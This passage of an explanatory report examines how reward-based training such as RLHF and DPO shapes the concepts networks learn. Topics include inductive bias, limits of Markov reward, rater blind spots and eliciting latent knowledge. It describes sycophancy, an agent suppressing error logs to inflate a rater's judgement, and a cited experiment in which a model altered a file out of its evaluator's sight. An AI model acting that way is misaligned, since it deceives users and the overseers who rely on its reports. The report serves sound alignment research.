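# Which concepts and values reward-based training can instil in neural networks

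## What it means for reward to instil a concept

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by scoring its outputs and adjusting the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward, a term that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces to the study of animal conditioning. Developers now use this method, often with rewards based on human ratings, to turn text-predicting networks into assistants. In this report, a concept is a way of sorting cases that a network can represent internally and use to choose its outputs. Reinforcement learning leaves a network with some concept that earned reward, which may not be the one its trainers intended.

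Developers who want an honest assistant might train it on thousands of factual questions, rewarding each answer that a human rater judges true. If the questions are easy enough that the raters are right every time, the concepts "say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" earn the same reward, because they produce the same answer to every training question. They produce different answers only when a user later asks about something on which the raters would have been wrong.

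Training instils honesty in a network if honesty then governs the network's behaviour, including in cases unlike the training cases. A rival concept is an unintended one that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training, such as "say what the rater believes". A network that has learned a rival concept can therefore score perfectly in training even if honesty doesn't govern its behaviour at all.

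### How reward changes a network

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of changing them. The algorithms that popularised reward training for language models belong to the policy-gradient family ("policy" is the field's word for the network considered as a chooser of actions). Lambert gives their common core as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

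Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action, which for the assistant are the question and its answer. $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. The gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

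The trainers want to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,R(a)$. Only $\pi$ depends on the parameters, so the slope of $J$ is $\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, this equals the average of $R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over answers that the network itself samples. An algorithm can therefore sample some answers, score them and take a step without differentiating $R$ or using any information about how it was computed. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, the update doesn't depend on what the trainers intended or why a rater gave a point. The step is the same whether the rater gave it because the answer was true or by mistake.

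Reward roughly strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. Williams, who introduced the early policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, called the gradient term the "characteristic eligibility", and Lambert explains that it assigns the reward to the parameters that produced the action. If the assistant is rewarded for answering "Canberra", the reward strengthens either its recall of a fact or its prediction of what an educated rater expects to hear, depending on which produced the answer. Reward also strengthens computations that contributed little this time but would have helped if they were a bit stronger, because a gradient measures how sensitive the answer's probability is to each parameter.

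$\Psi$ is usually the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. One common baseline for an answer is the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same question. Suppose the assistant produces four answers and three earn a point. Then $\Psi$ is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$ for each of those three and $0 - 1 = -1$ for the fourth. If all four earn a point, or none does, $\Psi$ is zero for every answer and the assistant learns nothing from that question.

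Lambert notes that such methods also give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same score. If a true answer opens with a compliment to the questioner, rewarding the answer reinforces the compliment too.

### Reward models, preference optimisation and the KL penalty

Human raters are too slow to provide all the scores that training needs, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on human or AI comparisons to score outputs. Its scores then serve as reward. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Under this assumption, raters prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Lambert writes that this at best compresses many dimensions of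 preference into one scalar.

A reward model is also a learner, so the honest assistant's problem now arises twice. The reward model has to learn "true" from comparisons that "agreeable" may fit as well or better, and the assistant then has to learn it from the reward model's scores. There is evidence that the first step goes wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of human preference data from the AI company Anthropic. The analysis found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. The competing concept in that data, agreement with the user's stated belief, is related but not identical to the one in the example, but the mechanism is the same.

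Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, later worked out when the second step increases sycophancy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is endorsing a user's false belief.) Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises when the starting model's answers to questions with a false premise earn a higher average reward if they agree with the premise than if they correct it. They attribute this bias to the learned reward, which optimisation then amplifies.

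Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and without sampling. It takes stored pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected by a rater, and gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the network from before this training and $\beta$ is a positive constant, so the implicit reward tracks how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The algorithm then minimises $-\log \sigma(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, which widens the gap between their implicit rewards. The updates are largest for pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. Lambert points out that because only the gap matters, the loss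 can fall while both answers become less likely, with the lost probability going to outputs that appear in none of the comparisons. He also judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less to the resulting models' performance than the starting model and the data, but which concept they learn is a separate question. A result obtained with DPO may not carry over to policy-gradient training, where the network learns from answers it generates during training.

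The third piece of machinery is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. The full objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting distribution, so reward changes it less. DPO targets the same objective, whose exact solution is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. According to Lambert, many developers drop the penalty in the newer training of reasoning models, where a program checks each answer against a known result.

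### Inductive bias

None of these mechanisms determines which of two concepts a network learns when both earn the same reward. That depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one solution over others that fit its training data equally well.

Finite data never determine a single rule, so what a network learns always depends partly on inductive bias. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe every question the assistant could meet. That makes $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, distinct cases. Training on 10,000 of them fixes the answer there and leaves 1,038,576 cases open. Each could go either way, so $2^{1,038,576}$ rules fit the data perfectly. Almost all of them are gibberish that no network would learn, but ruling them out already takes an inductive bias, and the remaining rules include sensible ones that give different answers in the open cases. *Learning Theory*, part of the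 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, states that "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere". It lists the sources of the bias: the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the architecture, the order of the training data, the way text is cut into tokens, regularisation (penalties such as the KL term) and the set-up in which the finished model runs.

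A toy version of the assistant illustrates the effect of a bias. It answers yes or no to a claim, and its leaning towards "yes" is $w_T t + w_B b$. Here $t$ is $+1$ if the claim is true and $-1$ if it is false, $b$ is $+1$ if the rater believes the claim and $-1$ if the rater disbelieves it, and $w_T$ and $w_B$ are the only parameters. In training $t$ and $b$ always match, so every policy-gradient step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. Even after a million rewarded answers, the assistant's response to a true claim that the rater disbelieves still depends on which weight was larger before training. If the weights started equal, the assistant is equally likely to answer yes or no.

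If the belief signal is three times as strong, so that the leaning is $w_T t + 3 w_B b$, and both weights start at zero, then the steps on $w_B$ are three times as large as those on $w_T$. The stronger signal also triples the effect of $w_B$ on the answer, so belief outweighs truth nine to one. The rewards were the same throughout. Real networks have billions of parameters and no labelled input for "truth", so these numbers do not carry over to them, but inductive bias refers to this kind of dependence on starting point and signal strength.

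More data of the same sort would not separate the two concepts in either the toy or the assistant. That requires cases in which the concepts lead to different answers, with the reward given to the right answer.

### Representing, using and valuing a concept

People often run together three claims about a trained network that need different evidence.

A network represents a concept when its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, carry information about that concept. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. A base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet trained on feedback, may well represent both which claims are true and which claims people commonly believe, since text is full of both. A probe that can identify true claims from the assistant's activations shows that the information is there, but not that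 any of the assistant's answers depend on it.

A network uses a concept when its outputs depend on it. If an assistant uses the concept of truth, its answer changes when the truth of the claim changes and everything else stays fixed. This is closer to what the developers wanted, but it still falls short. An assistant could work out what is true as a step towards predicting what a well-informed rater will think. Nearly all its answers would then depend on what is true, and it would pass most tests of use. But if a question came with signs that the person asking held a mistaken view, its answer would match that view.

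To say that a network values a concept is to claim, further, that it treats the concept as what matters. A network that values honesty uses the concept to judge actions or outcomes as better or worse. In slides on reinforcement learning, de Font Reaulx defines basic value by its role in cognition, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. This definition doesn't assume that values exist out in the world. It also implies that valuing can be recognised in behaviour, because inference can change what an agent wants without any new reward. For example, someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories. The account is about agents in general, and for a language model "motivation" has to mean something more minimal, perhaps how much a consideration affects which output is selected. Still, it suggests a test. Suppose the assistant finds out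 from a document that one of its stock phrases misleads readers. If avoiding false impressions is what matters in its choices, it should stop using the phrase without further training, whereas an assistant with only a reinforced habit of saying true sentences would keep using it.

The word "value" can also cause confusion. As Lambert observes, it means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. A network can estimate future reward very well without having anything like a moral or ethical principle.

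The network might also come to value reward itself instead of the intended concept, since the rule "give whichever answer scores" fits the assistant's training data perfectly. The policy gradient neither guarantees nor rules this out. Reward scales the updates to the network's parameters and need not appear in its input, so the network comes to pursue reward only if some computation about reward was helping to produce the rewarded answers. Language models have already been trained on a lot of text about raters, tests and scores, so it is plausible that such computations are available when reward training starts.

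### Four conditions

On this picture, whether reward instils a given concept depends on four conditions. This division is a way to organise the evidence, and nobody has proved it.

1. The feedback separates the intended concept from its rivals, and pays more for the intended one.
2. The network can represent the concept, and training can find it.
3. The concept wins against rivals that also earn reward.
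4. The behaviour occurs often enough for reward to reach it.

An honest assistant can never earn more reward than one that says what its raters believe, because raters reward the answers they believe. It earns less whenever those beliefs are false. Correcting the ratings would not solve this problem, since *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a formal version of these two assistants, that both can fit even perfect feedback. Real ratings also contain errors. *Truthful AI* (2021) warned that people would struggle to evaluate statements they could not have produced themselves, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in the training signal.

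When feedback rewards honesty and another concept equally, the network may still learn honesty if its inductive bias favours it. The less the feedback distinguishes between concepts, the more the outcome depends on which one is easiest for the network to learn and on what the network learned in earlier training. Being unable to represent the concept is a more serious problem. If an assistant cannot work out whether a long proof is valid, rewarding it for correct verdicts on proofs will strengthen its reliance on whatever else predicts those verdicts, such as a confident tone in the proof.

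How often the behaviour occurs, which goes by the name of coverage, matters because policy-gradient training learns only from what the network actually does. Suppose the assistant gives an honest answer with probability $p$ and a flattering one otherwise, with rewards $R_h$ and $R_f$, and let a single parameter set the log-odds between them. Averaging the policy-gradient step over both answers gives

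$$p\,(1-p)\,(R_h - R_f)$$

When the two rewards are equal, the expected step is zero. When honesty earns more reward but the assistant is honest only 1% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, against 0.25 at even odds, so learning starts some 25 times more slowly, and at $p = 0$ it never starts. The same product also limits how fast a model learns unwanted behaviour. It appears in the expression that Shapira and colleagues derive for the change in sycophancy, and they conclude that a model which almost never defers to the user on some question will barely drift towards flattery there, even under a biased reward. Supervised fine-tuning trains a network to imitate examples written by someone else, so it can teach behaviour that the network rarely or never produces. DPO can do this too, if another writer or model produced the chosen answers.

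How well anyone can predict the outcome is an open research question. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million that includes public money, adopted AISI's agenda as its list of work to fund. The agenda's questions on learning theory include whether there are critical periods in which a model picks up most of its goal-like representations, how much of its later behaviour depends on its random initialisation, and which optimisers and architectures tilt a network towards helpful or deceptive behaviour. *Learning Theory* describes most explanations of why models fail on unfamiliar inputs as "post-hoc stories" that could not have predicted the failure. *understanding and controlling llm generalization*, a researcher's notes on the same problem, gives a reason for urgency. Evaluators have difficulty selecting against some kinds of misbehaviour, including scheming, by looking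 at outputs alone, so for those kinds developers may have to rely on a network's default tendency to learn one policy over another.

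## Judgements that feedback cannot express or cannot tell apart

Feedback can fail to separate an intended concept from other concepts for two reasons. Sometimes no reward of the permitted form ranks the intended behaviour above the alternatives, so the trainers' judgement is inexpressible. In other cases such a reward exists, but the raters' feedback fits other rewards equally well, so the judgement is unidentifiable.

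Even a perfect learner with unlimited data could not use feedback to learn judgements that it cannot express or distinguish, because the feedback lacks the necessary information. These limits do not depend on the learner, whereas inductive bias does.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes an environment as a set of states, and the agent chooses an action in each one. In the simplest case, a policy is a rule that fixes the action for every state. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). The agent maximises total reward over time, usually with a discount on later rewards.

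Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

Abel and colleagues give an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Policy "12" takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right, and the other three policies are named the same way. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so only 12 and 21 are acceptable. They show that any reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes 11 and 22 optimal.

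The reason is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Policies 12 and 11 differ only in the right state, so for 12 to beat 11, action 2 must earn more than action 1 in that state. For 21 to beat 22, action 1 must earn more than action 2 in the same state. No reward can meet both conditions. The trainers can at best leave all four policies tied, and the agent's inductive bias then determines whether it ends up with an acceptable one.

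In ordinary judgements, whether an action is right in one state often depends on what the agent does in another. For example, an editor may accept British or American spelling as long as the writer doesn't mix them. A score that depends only on the current word can't rank both consistent styles above a mixture.

In another of their examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in what it does in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, because the agent never receives any reward for the action on which they differ.

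Such cases also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found sets that no reward could express under nearly every setting they tried. The expressible share fell as the policies in a set differed more from one another, though they caution that this trend may be specific to these environments. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known, finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for anyone who wants a concept to govern behaviour outside the training cases.

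Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at whole classes of useful tasks. They note that if a task is just one deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of the imperfect ones therefore matters.

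By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose trainers want an assistant to be as helpful as possible while meeting a minimum level of honesty. If one point of honesty counts as much as ten points of helpfulness, a policy scores higher when it gives up one point of honesty to gain eleven of helpfulness, even if that takes it below the minimum. Changing the weights changes this exchange rate but doesn't create a minimum. For the same reason, a single reward can't give honesty strict priority over helpfulness, except in degenerate cases.

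Markov rewards also cannot express aversion to risk. Suppose trainers prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises its average score takes it. Economists model caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total, which gives the safe policy about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, the totals under one are just a rescaled and shifted version of the totals under the other. (The proof assumes that each step of delay leaves at least half of a reward's value.) Taking the square root preserves the ranking but is not a rescaling and shift, so no Markov reward can add up to the square root of the original total. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the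 agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

Skalse and Abate call a third class of tasks modal because they concern what is possible. Examples are "You should always be able to return to the start state" and an instruction to leave the user able to undo every change. In one known environment, trainers can list the states with no way back and penalise them. In a new environment, other states may have no way back, which would make the list wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment.

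### Rewards that depend on history

Rewards don't have to be Markov. In the alternating two-state example, trainers could give a point whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. This requires a memory of only one action, and both acceptable policies would then score higher than both unacceptable ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which keep a small record of past events and base rewards on it, can induce some rankings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend reward machines and temporal logics (formal languages for describing sequences of events) for preferences that extend over time. However, the number of possible histories grows very fast with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that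 it is reasonable to learn a general reward over histories.

Rewards over histories can also express risk aversion, since trainers can wait until the end and give the square root of the total as the reward. But they can't express modal tasks in unfamiliar environments, because a history doesn't record what could have happened.

For language models, this reply removes much of the problem. A rater who scores a finished answer is already judging a history, so they can easily reward consistent spelling. The problem remains for requirements that apply across conversations. Suppose an assistant should divide its recommendations evenly between two equally good charities. Each recommendation is fine on its own, so if conversations are scored separately, an assistant that always names the same charity earns as much reward as one that alternates. This limit applies to training on a single score, but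 not to reinforcement learning in general. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that handle strict priorities and thresholds, and they sketch a policy-gradient method for any smooth function of several average rewards. For a value like honesty, the more serious obstacle is that feedback may fail to identify it.

### What comparisons fix and what they leave open

Most feedback on language models takes the form of comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, each probability $P$ that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ corresponds to exactly one difference in score. If a constant $\beta$ multiplies that difference, to allow for how closely choices follow scores, solving the formula gives

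$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, if raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, A scores about one point more than B, and B about two points more than C. The scores could be 3, 2 and 0, or 103, 102 and 100. Both sets put the answers in the same order and imply that raters prefer A to C about 95% of the time. The comparisons leave open only a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect what the assistant should do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) recalls a proof that the same is true for whole trajectories, so unlimited comparisons by raters who see everything and choose according to the formula completely determine the best policy.

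That guarantee depends on the formula describing the raters correctly. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and all the scores together leaves every probability unchanged, so a rater who likes honesty and picks what she likes produces the same data as one who dislikes honesty and reliably picks what she dislikes. Developers exclude the second rater by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which is sensible but not something they learned from the comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models of human decision-making doesn't rule out such perverse interpretations.

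### When raters cannot see everything

The guarantee also fails when raters see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues model a rater who forms beliefs about what might have produced each observation and compares observations by the average value of those possibilities. Standard training then learns how good each trajectory looks to that rater.

The paper's example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The agent can try to install CUDA with normal logging, try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop after the driver. In the paper, a successful installation is worth 11, a visible failure −4, and stopping early 1. We can set the value of a hidden failure at −5, because the rater dislikes concealment, and assume that the installation succeeds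 half the time.

Normal logging then has a true expected value of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$, and hiding errors has a true expected value of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3$. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping early. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely values that log at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. The rater therefore values hiding errors at $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$, against 3.5 for normal logging, so training selects the policy that hides errors. This happens unless the rater, on seeing that log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above $5/6$.

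A suspicious rater can also lead training to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but to this rater stopping looks worth −4.4. Training instead selects trying the installation with normal logging, which is worth only −2.5, because the rater can see from the log that the agent hid nothing.

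Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, standard training that selects a wrong policy must show at least one of these failures. They argue that the same holds for DPO, since it learns from the same comparisons. In their experiments, they fitted a reward to a simulated rater's choices and then computed the best policy for that reward. In the installation example, behaviour switched where the theory predicted. The experiments used no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how often the problem arises in practice.

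One remedy is to treat the feedback as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand appeared to be holding it. If the trainers know that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can take the approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward grasping from then on.

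Even if we know exactly what the rater believes, several rewards may fit the feedback. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Feedback on that log reveals only the average of the values for open success and success with errors suppressed, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 11 and 11 fit exactly as well as 1 and 21. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors, and comparing more logs would not count against that pair. In general, feedback cannot reveal any change to the values that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

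Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as "the hand holds the ball". The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the observations are varied enough to span, in the linear-algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. For example, if a rater always believes that confident answers are correct and hesitant ones wrong, trainers can't tell from her feedback whether she cares about confidence or correctness. Trainers can use a broader model of the rater in place of the exact one, provided that it can reproduce the exact one and its own ambiguity disappears. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network. The proposal is theoretical, and applying it to honesty is awkward because the trainers need to know what the rater believes in the very cases where she is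 mistaken.

### Honesty as the hard case

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argued that a model trained to answer questions truthfully may learn to report what a human would believe. In their scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Its reporter has access to the predictor's internal computation, and humans train the reporter by supervised learning to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

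A reporter that they call the direct translator converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. Its rival, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, and gives that as its answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The argument can be set out in five premises:

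1. The predictor has information about what happened that the humans lack.
2. The training answers come from human judgement, in cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence.
3. In those cases the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
4. Better training data will not reliably break the tie.
5. Nothing else in training guarantees that the network learns the direct translator.

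The network may therefore learn the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues argue only that this could happen, because they want a method that works in the worst case and count any plausible failure against a method.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports its claim about hidden information by arguing that a network can hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somewhere. It models the predictor as a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, and concedes that a real network would be messier. A critic could reply that a network made of loose heuristics might contain no definite fact about the diamond to translate into human terms. That would weaken the claim that the network conceals what it knows, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to know whether the diamond is still there.

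Programs can check some mathematical results and test some code, so training in those areas need not rely on human judgement alone. A model that reproduces common human errors there loses reward, which lets training distinguish correct answers from answers that people mistakenly accept. Developers still have to hope that the model extends the same concept to questions that nobody can check. It could instead learn to predict the program's result where answers can be checked and human opinion where they can't.

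The premise that both reporters give the same answers has held up best. Friedl and colleagues' proof supports it even for perfect feedback, and Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistakes by the raters favour the human simulator. *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes the corresponding argument for reinforcement learning, using the example of a critic, a component trained to predict reward from a chatbot's internal computation. To predict the user's replies, the chatbot needs to represent both its own beliefs and the user's. A critic that checks the text against the user's beliefs is therefore about as simple as one that checks it against the chatbot's beliefs, and it predicts reward better. The essay adds that this critic learns from scratch, whereas current language models are first trained on human text and probably owe much of their good behaviour to it.

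Experiments support the part of the argument about mistaken raters. Lang and Forré describe three from 2024. In one by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. Denison and colleagues observed a language model altering a file out of its simulated evaluator's sight, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators, who had limited time or competence, into overrating answers and programs. In all three experiments, the raters were wrong or uninformed about what they were rewarding, so the results don't show which reporter a network learns when every training answer is correct, the harder question that Christiano and colleagues raised.

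The most natural remedy is better data, and Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get it. In one, a human operator tampers with the vault herself and labels the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses and she exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90. The observer would miss the tampering, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would not match her label. A reporter that simulates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would still match every label. It fails only when the AI system tampers in a way beyond human understanding, perhaps through some unfamiliar behaviour of transistors.

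AI assistants could extend human understanding, but training a network may discover things more efficiently than any process of explaining them to people, which would leave some of the predictor's information inaccessible to them. If humans instead adopted whatever model of the world predicts best, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

These counterexamples show that no amount of better data guarantees success. But each improvement leaves fewer questions on which the two reporters give different answers. A developer who cares about today's systems could reasonably be more reassured by this than Christiano and colleagues are, since a failure that requires physics unknown to humans is a much smaller problem than one that requires a careless rater.

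### Breaking the tie by other means

Christiano and colleagues conclude that if the training answers don't favour the direct translator, developers need regularisation or some other source of inductive bias that does. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, ran a prize contest for proposals.

One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator's answers depend only on the actions and the footage, while the direct translator's answers also change with the predictor's information about events off camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* give the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a human would consider possible given the footage. Its answers vary as required but are no more honest than the human simulator's. If simulating a human is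 much easier than translating, this randomised version is too.

*elk contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the predictor base its forecasts on answers in human language. A human simulator's answers leave out whatever people can't see, so forecasts based on them would be worse whenever good prediction requires superhuman understanding. The direct translator would then have a lower training loss instead of tying with the human simulator. But the proposal assumes that human concepts can carry the information the predictor needs. If they can't, the restriction makes the predictor worse, or encourages it to pack extra information into its answers in a form people don't understand.

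Either proposal works, if it works at all, by changing which solution training tends to reach. Without such a change, the outcome depends on the learner's existing biases, including a general bias towards simple solutions. Lang and colleagues' installation experiments show this on a small scale. They took four settings in which standard training chose the wrong policy and repeated the training with a correct model of the rater's beliefs. In two of the four, the rater's choices still fitted many different rewards, including some that favour hiding errors. The agent hid errors in one of these two settings and behaved correctly in the other, which Lang and colleagues put down to luck, since the feedback did not determine which of those rewards the fitting procedure would reach.

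## Concepts that networks learn easily and concepts they miss

A network may be able to represent a concept and still never learn it. Training follows the gradient, and for some families of concepts the gradient is almost the same whichever concept is the target. Training then doesn't lead to the right one, however large the network is and however accurate the feedback.

The textbook case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or even number of ones at a chosen set of positions. If the chosen positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 1011 is "odd".

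### Why gradients miss parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used supervised learning to try to teach a network parity, which is whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They picked a random subset of the $d$ input bits and trained a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ units on random strings labelled with the correct answers. For 30 bits, the network had 300 hidden units, although only 31 are needed in a known construction, restated in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025). Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

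To explain this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how much the gradient would change if the target were a different subset. For a network with parameters $w$, the variance of the gradient across all $2^d$ possible targets satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var} \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

where $G(w)$ bounds the typical size of the gradient of the network's output. The bound is $G^2/1{,}024$ for 10 bits and $G^2/1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ for 30. Taking square roots, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most 1/32 of $G$ for 10 bits and 1/32,768 of $G$ for 30. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and with 1,000 examples the sampling error is itself roughly $G/32$. At 30 bits, a batch would need about a billion examples before the signal was as large as the noise.

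The bound has a geometric explanation. Under squared loss, the target $h$ affects the gradient only through the average of $h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)$, where $p_w$ is the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are perpendicular as vectors. The squared projections of a vector onto $2^d$ perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, so their average is at most $1/2^d$ of that squared length.

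Reward-based training has the same problem. Suppose the network immediately answers "odd" or "even" and earns a point when it is right. Let $h(x) = \pm 1$ be the correct answer, and let $m_w(x)$ be the probability that the network gives the answer coded $+1$ minus the probability that it gives the other. The average reward is the average of $(1 + h(x)\,m_w(x))/2$, and its gradient depends on $h$ only through the average of $h(x)\,\nabla m_w(x)$. This has the same form as before, so the same argument applies.

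Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so a few dozen are enough to recover a subset of 30 bits by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations.

The 2017 result concerns only the parity of a random subset, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of a whole string. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity, since the right algorithm could reconstruct the subset from gradients on individual inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already conjectured that carefully chosen starting parameters would make parity learnable. Shoshani and Shamir accept that sufficiently contrived networks can learn parity by imitating a general-purpose computer.

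They closed part of the gap for ordinary networks by proving that the number of steps needed to learn even a parity fixed in advance grows exponentially with the number of chosen bits. The proof assumes one hidden layer, standard random starting parameters and noisy gradient descent. Its constants are loose, so with ordinary settings it covers only parities over roughly a thousand bits or more, while in experiments training stalls near 30.

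Few of the judgements that trainers care about behave like parity. Someone who knows 29 of the bits in a 30-bit parity still knows nothing about the answer, whereas many clues to honesty are informative on their own. For example, an answer that contradicts the document it cites is usually bad, whatever else it contains. Parity is useful because it isolates what makes a concept hard to find, which is the number of features a learner has to combine before any of them starts to predict reward.

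### Learning in steps

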